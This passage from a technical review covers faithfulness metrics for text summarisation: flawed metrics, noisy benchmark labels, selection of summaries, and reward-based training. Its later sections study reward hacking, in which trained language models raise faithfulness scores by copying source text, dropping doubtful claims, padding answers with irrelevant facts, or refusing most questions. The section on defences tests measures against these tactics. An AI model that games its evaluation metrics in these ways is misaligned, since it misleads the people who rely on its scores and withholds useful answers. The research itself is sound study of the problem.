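That fall is hard to interpret. The negated versions were supposed to express the same meaning with added negatives, as in "not inexpensive" for "expensive". When Mujahid and colleagues checked the rewrites with an entailment model, it marked 56% of the negated legal sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with 3% or less for every other type of rewrite. They reply that a summary can keep its overall meaning when single sentences seem to contradict the original. But in one negated summary they print, the claim that certain neural networks learn from observations has become a claim that they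 do not. Many of MiniCheck's lower scores may therefore be correct. Ramprasad and Wallace found that MiniCheck and UniEval often penalise negations that preserve the meaning, so part of the fall probably does reflect a weakness in the metric.

Another problem is that the original summaries scored low. On science fiction stories, MiniCheck gave expert-written summaries an average of 0.56, and SummaC-Conv gave them 0.23. No one checked these summaries for errors, but experts are unlikely to have made enough mistakes to explain such low scores. A better explanation is that one sentence about a plot can depend on evidence from all over the story. More context helped several metrics. On the legal summaries, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when each retrieved sentence came with two neighbouring sentences on either side instead of none.

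### Right names, wrong relationship

Katwe and colleagues built a metric for relation errors, such as the claim that the FDA rejected the vaccine. It extracts subject-verb-object triples, such as (FDA, approve, vaccine), from the source, the reference and the generated summary, and measures how much the three sets overlap. It marks negated verbs separately, so "not approve" would not match "approve".

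The method keeps only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so it probably discards years written as figures. If so, the wrong Ebola date would leave the triple unchanged. "Regulators cleared" would not match "FDA approved". The metric also gives credit for triples shared with the reference, even if the source doesn't support them. Katwe and colleagues used it to compare summarisation systems but did not report how well it agrees with human judgements of errors, so its accuracy is unknown.

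### Errors in the human labels

Benchmark scores also depend on the people who labelled the data. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested whether annotators reject a summary for a single false sentence, as the usual definition of faithfulness requires. They had five language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, the human label for a whole text consistently matched the average sentence judgement better than it matched the lowest one. The other two gave mixed results. They then looked at texts that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. On review, 61 of 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful.

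Because these labels are lenient, a metric that averages over sentences, as SummaC does, can match them more closely than one that correctly fails a summary for a single false statement.

Labels can also be too strict. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, used language models to find suspicious labels and reviewed those by hand. They judged 6.7% of the examples mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. In the CNN/DailyMail portion, the number of examples labelled "unsupported" fell from 47 to 21 after the review. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to whole benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the data first.

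Cleaning the labels moved MiniCheck from second to fifth of nine checkers and OpenAI's o1 from third to second. The method may favour language models somewhat, because people reviewed only labels that at least one model disputed. Still, noisy labels probably explain part of why scores on LLM-AggreFact level off just below 80%.

Some summary sentences can't be clearly labelled faithful or unfaithful. In one example from Ding and colleagues, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won his sixth green jacket, and the summary credits him with six Masters titles. The summary is right, but readers can tell from the article only if they know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. About 9% of the sentences in VeriGray needed outside knowledge of this kind. Ding and colleagues gave them a separate label instead of forcing annotators to choose between the two.

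### Gains from newer judges

Several recent changes have made checkers more accurate. *ThinknCheck* trained a model with only 1 billion parameters to reason before giving a verdict. The model scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 57.5% for a version without the reasoning. Seo and colleagues found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt helped nearly every language model they tested. With these examples, o1 reached an F1 score of 88.7 on the cleaned labels, averaged over supported and unsupported claims.

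Seo and colleagues also trained a small checker on artificial claims that require combining facts from several documents. Its score rose from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer, a benchmark that needs such reasoning. This training targets the problem of scattered evidence, but HoVer's claims are about Wikipedia articles, not summaries.

The largest gain on FaithBench came from giving the judge human annotations of other summaries of the same article, a method Tamber and colleagues call FaithJudge. With nine annotated summaries in the prompt, o3-mini reached 84.0%, compared with its best result of 68.8% without them. FaithJudge suits a leaderboard that tests every new model on the same articles, but it doesn't help with a new document, which has no annotations.

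Checkers are more dependable when they can leave difficult cases to people. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two fast models both confidently accepted 5,911 claims, and 98.7% of those were supported, compared with 78% of all claims. When Ding and colleagues kept only the sentences that GPT-5, with access to web pages, rated as explicitly supported by the source, fewer than 4% were hallucinated. These sentences made up more than 60% of the total.

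## Using faithfulness metrics to select summaries and train models

A metric that often misjudges single summaries may still help choose among several summaries of the same document. Maynez and colleagues tried this on the 500 XSum articles they had already annotated. For each article, they kept whichever of the four systems' summaries their entailment model rated most likely to follow from the article.

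| | ROUGE-1 | Faithful | Faithful or factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four systems | 32.9 | 23.5% | 28.6% |
| Best single system | 38.4 | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| Selected by entailment | 35.9 | 31.5% | 38.6% |
| Selected by entailment model retrained on the annotations | 37.3 | 31.7% | 38.8% |

Selecting summaries by entailment produced more faithful summaries than the best single system, but with a lower ROUGE-1 score. The lower score is weak evidence against the method, because three of the four candidates came from systems that scored much lower than the best one, and choosing at random would have given an average ROUGE-1 of 32.9. More than two-thirds of the selected summaries still contained a hallucination.

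Some of those failures were unavoidable, since no selector can succeed when all the candidates are unfaithful. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested selection with better candidates. They used Gigaword, a dataset for generating news headlines from an article's first sentence. They sorted the training headlines by how many of their words came from the source and trained a separate version of BART on each quarter of them. Crowd workers then judged the four versions' headlines for 200 articles.

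When the researchers used the workers' judgements to pick the most faithful and least extractive headline, 98.0% of the judgements on the chosen headlines were "faithful". When they used FactCC, retrained on those judgements, the figure was 84.2%. The first figure is biased upward because the same judgements both selected and scored the headlines. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that FactCC's errors limited the results more than any shortage of faithful candidates did.

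Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, scored 16 candidate summaries on agreement with the source and added a second criterion, agreement with 64 other summaries from the same model. An unusual error should conflict with most of the other summaries, but an error that the model makes nearly every time will not.

On CNN/DailyMail, selecting sampled summaries with the source-based metric FENICE alone raised the score on a similar metric, FIZZ, from 39.4 to 55.8. Also selecting for agreement with the other sampled summaries raised it less, to 52.4. This combined method scored higher on MENLI (10.4, compared with 6.0 for FENICE alone), but it also used MENLI to measure agreement, so each method did best on the metric closest to the one it used for selection. Better evidence for the combined method is that human evaluators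 preferred its summaries to those of other systems. ROUGE-1 also rose slightly, from 40.0 to 40.6, so selecting for faithfulness does not always lower overlap with the reference.

### Training on entailment

Selection can only choose from what a model already writes. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used entailment as a reward instead. They started with T5, a language model from Google, and trained it in the ordinary way to predict XSum references. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using this reward for a summary y of article x:

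(1 − α) × log P(entailed) − α × log(p_new(y | x) ÷ p_start(y | x))

P(entailed) is a separate entailment model's estimate of the probability that the article entails the summary. The second term is a drift penalty, which lowers the reward when the summary is more probable under the model in training than under the starting model. It is meant to keep the model from losing its ability to summarise while it is trained for entailment. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

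The effect of α is easiest to see in the model that would maximise this reward on average. A standard result gives its probabilities, up to a constant for each article:

p_best(y | x) ∝ p_start(y | x) × P(entailed)^((1 − α) ÷ α)

Roit and colleagues used α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, which make the exponent 9 and 4. Suppose one summary has an entailment probability of 0.9 and another 0.5, and the starting model gives them equal probability. The optimal model would make the first about 198 times as likely as the second with α = 0.1, and about 10 times as likely with α = 0.2. If the first summary is instead a copied sentence that the starting model makes 100 times less likely than the second, the optimal model would make it about twice as likely as the second with α = 0.1, but only about a tenth as likely with α = 0.2. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a small change in α can determine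 whether the model favours copying.

Three human raters answered yes-or-no questions about each summary of 100 XSum articles. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers (margin of error about 5 points) next to automatic scores for the whole test set. "Trained on filtered references" means ordinary training on only the references that the entailment model accepted.

| | Fully supported | Has main idea | Concise | Entailment model accepts | ROUGE-1 | Length (tokens) | Words found in article |
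|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 63.9% | 45.3 | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| Trained on filtered references | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 74.5% | 43.8 | 20.7 | 69.2% |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 83.2% | 44.8 | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 94.7% | 41.8 | 17.7 | 75.0% |
| Reference summaries | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 | – | – | – | – |

With the weaker drift penalty, the share of fully supported summaries doubled while ROUGE-1 fell by 3.5 points. Much of that fall may be due to the references, which raters found fully supported less often than any system's summaries. When a model stops adding unsupported details, it loses the overlap it had when those details sometimes matched the reference.

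The trained model used more of the article's words, but it did not simply copy sentences. A measure of the length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98. Raters also found that its summaries captured the main idea more often, even though they were shorter. The two versions differed in sampling settings as well as in α, so the drift penalty may not explain all of the difference between them.

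The entailment model used as the reward overstated how faithful the summaries were. It accepted 94.7% of the final model's summaries, while the raters found 56.6% fully supported. But the two measures rose by similar amounts during training, 31 points for the entailment model and 29 for the raters, so the summaries did become more faithful.

Roit and colleagues also followed summaries through training with α = 0.2 and studied 60 for which the entailment model's label changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27, the summary had lost a detail. One, for example, no longer mentioned that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter". In 13, a detail had become vaguer, as when astronauts who had "landed in Florida" became astronauts who had "returned to Earth". Losing a useful secondary detail would not lower a summary's ratings on any of the questions the raters answered,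 and may even raise its rating for conciseness.

The reward had missed most of the remaining errors. By majority vote, raters found 39 of the final model's 100 summaries not fully supported, and 28 of these had a small addition such as a name, place or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, which the article did not mention. The entailment model had accepted most of these summaries, possibly because it relied on information from its training data rather than the article. Further training on the same reward would not remove such errors.

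The trade-off with ROUGE almost disappeared on Reddit posts. The entailment model already accepted 94.1% of the starting model's summaries, and training raised this to 99.4% while lowering ROUGE-1 by only 0.2 points. Because few summaries needed correcting, training did little to move them away from the references.

### Training on pairs where two metrics agree

Roit and colleagues needed an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, used two cheaper and weaker metrics. One was SummaC-Conv. The other, SBERTScore, matches each summary sentence with the most similar source sentence, using sentence embeddings. Their method has four steps:

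1. Generate two similarly worded summaries of each document, for example the two that the model rates most probable.
2. Score both summaries against the document with each metric.
3. Keep the pair only if both metrics prefer the same summary.
4. Train the model by direct preference optimisation to make the preferred summary more likely than the other.

Similar wording matters because it leaves fewer differences in style that could affect the scores. Turning scores into preferences also avoids combining two metrics with different scales in one formula.

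The third step removes some mistakes by dropping pairs on which the two metrics disagree. Suppose each metric prefers the wrong summary in 30% of pairs, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%, so they agree in 58% and the filter removes the other 42%. Of the pairs that remain, 84% are ranked correctly. If the metrics always make the same mistakes, they always agree and the filter removes nothing. In practice, the filter removed between 27% and 37% of the pairs.

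The table gives the results on XSum. Training did not use AlignScore. The last column shows how often, across 500 articles, ChatGPT preferred the new summary to the original model's.

| | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after | New summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 25.0 | 22.3 | 44.2% |
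| Llama 3.2 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 39.0% |

BART, the oldest and smallest of the four models, gained the most and reached about the same AlignScore as the newer ones. Using both metrics with the filter worked much better for BART than using either metric alone. With pairs made from its two most probable summaries, BART's AlignScore reached 71.4 with SBERTScore alone, 79.7 with SummaC alone, 78.5 with both metrics but no filter, and 86.6 with both metrics and the filter. However, the filter slightly lowered GPT-J's score with the same kind of pairs.

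These gains are less certain than Roit and colleagues' because no human raters confirmed them. AlignScore is also not fully independent of SummaC. Both scores favoured copying over paraphrase in Mujahid and colleagues' tests, so a model trained with SummaC could raise its AlignScore by copying more.

ChatGPT preferred the original model's summaries in three of the four comparisons on XSum and in all four on Reddit posts, mostly, it said, because they contained more detail. Ye and colleagues explain that their models left out details to reduce the risk of error. Roit and colleagues' raters rewarded a similar change because they were asked about conciseness separately, so the result depends partly on what judges are asked to assess.

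Training BART on people's overall preferences lowered its AlignScore on Reddit posts from 84.9 to 73.1, while Ye and colleagues' method raised it to 94.2. Yet ChatGPT chose the less faithful model's summaries about 60% of the time.

### Copying, omission and irrelevant facts

A model can satisfy a faithfulness reward with worse summaries, most simply by copying text from the article. Maynez and colleagues warned that entailment "can easily be gamed" because an article always entails its own first sentence. Copying that sentence would earn a perfect entailment score but only 16.3 ROUGE-1 on XSum, so they recommended using entailment together with a reference-based metric.

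Copying can also make a training method look better than it is. Ladhak and colleagues used their four versions of BART to estimate how faithful a system would be if it changed only by copying more. The last column of the next table gives the faithfulness expected at each system's level of copying, interpolated between those versions. Loss truncation drops training examples that the model predicts very poorly, which are often faulty. The DAE method ignores words in the references that DAE labels as unsupported.

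| Gigaword headlines | Words found in source | Judged faithful | Expected from copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selection by retrained FactCC | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation and DAE both beat ordinary BART, but neither beat a version of BART that copied as much from the source. Selecting summaries with FactCC did beat such a version, by 2.5 points. With 200 articles, that lead could partly be chance, although the result was similar on a collection of how-to articles.

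A much more extreme case comes from Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, who trained models to write long answers to questions from retrieved passages. The task is not summarisation, but the reward was a typical faithfulness metric, the share of an answer's sentences that a version of MiniCheck found supported. Let ρ be the share of sentences that the model copies, and let s_c and s_a be the shares of copied and original sentences that the passages support. Then:

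reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

Human annotators found 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of newly written ones unsupported in one collection. At these rates, a model that copies 80% of its sentences instead of 40% raises its reward from 0.92 to 0.96, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

Training the language model Qwen3.5-9B on this reward raised the share of copied words from 38.8% to 72.8%. Average answer length fell from 74 words to 14. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100, but a score for including the correct short answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

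Omitting doubtful claims can raise the reward for a similar reason. Suppose a summary makes five claims, four with a 95% chance of being supported and one with a 50% chance. The expected share of supported claims is 86%, and dropping the doubtful one raises it to 95%. In general, dropping a claim raises the expected share whenever that claim's chance of being supported is below the summary's average. If the reward instead depends on the whole summary being supported, dropping any claim that is less than certain raises the expected reward.

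An overlap reward has almost the opposite effect, since adding a word can raise the expected score even if the word is wrong four times in five. The ROUGE reward improved the X-ray summariser partly by making it report more findings, which a faithfulness reward alone would not encourage. Roit and colleagues saw the extreme result of a faithfulness reward when they trained the smallest of three T5 models, which has 220 million parameters. Its summaries shrank to half the length of the references while their entailment scores rose.

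Adding true but unimportant sentences can also raise a summary's score. If one of a summary's two sentences is false, adding a true one raises the share of supported sentences from 50% to 67% but leaves the error in place. Ramprasad and Wallace appended random source sentences to summaries that contained errors. For most of the metrics they tested, this raised the score by about as much as correcting the error did, or more.

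In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a reward used to train models to write accurate long answers. The reward's main term is S ÷ (1 + T), where T is the number of claims and S is the number that evidence supports. An answer with five claims, all supported, gets 0.83 and one with 20 gets 0.95, whether or not the extra 15 address the question. When they reproduced the method, 36% of the trained model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. But other models that wrote long answers included such claims at least as often, so the reward may have failed to discourage them rather than caused them.

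### Defences

The drift penalty is the usual defence, and it worked well for Roit and colleagues' largest model. It failed for their smallest, perhaps because staying close to a weak starting model does not ensure good summaries. Pham and colleagues tested a drift penalty and a direct penalty for copying on Qwen3.5-9B. In the next table, a sentence counts as empty if the checker accepts it when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

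| | Reward | Words copied | Answer length (words) | Empty sentences | Refusals to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

The drift penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The copying penalty reduced copying, but the model again turned to an easy alternative and declined most questions.

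Pham and colleagues therefore changed the reward so that a sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the model did not copy most of it, and it adds something beyond the question. Training also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence earns no credit for appearing in a good answer.

They tested four models on five collections of questions. In the median case, the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of those sentences that were supported rose by 46%. Human annotators confirmed a smaller improvement for one model, whose share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. However, the method counts close paraphrases as original, and the trained models were less willing to decline questions that the passages could not answer. Summarisation would also need a different test for empty sentences, because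 there is usually no question to compare them with.

Another approach is to penalise only false additions. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, argue that true background facts can help readers. They built a classifier that labels names, dates and numbers as true or false, mainly from the probabilities language models assign them with and without the article. They then trained BART on XSum references with a negative reward for the items labelled false. Because the model learns from fixed texts, it cannot search for new summaries that fool the classifier.

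The share of items in BART's summaries that the classifier labelled true rose from 82.8% to 92.5%. That figure is probably too high, because the classifier found only 56% of false additions in a test against human labels. Two metrics not used in training also improved, FEQA from 25.9 to 27.3 and DAE from 34.6 to 40.8, while ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 43.0. The share of words absent from the article barely changed, from 27.9% to 26.9%, so copying explains little of the gain. However, the reward permits true additions that the article doesn't support, which readers who need strict faithfulness want to avoid.

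A metric not used in training is a useful check on all these methods. Roit and colleagues used Q², which compares answers to questions about the summary and the article. Scores rose from 41.1 to 54.8 with the weaker drift penalty, so the gain was not limited to the entailment model they trained on. But a second metric can share the first one's weaknesses, such as giving higher scores to summaries padded with meaningless phrases. Measuring length and copying helps detect the simplest ways to raise a score without improving the summary, and human raters can check for the others.

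Independent reproductions have so far been discouraging. Amatya and colleagues repeated five methods for training models to be factual and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method, none improved it substantially. However, they used smaller training budgets than the original studies, in one case only a tenth of the published number of steps. The methods also trained models to give long and short answers to questions, mostly without a source document, so the findings do not show that Roit and colleagues' or Ye and colleagues' results would fail to reproduce.
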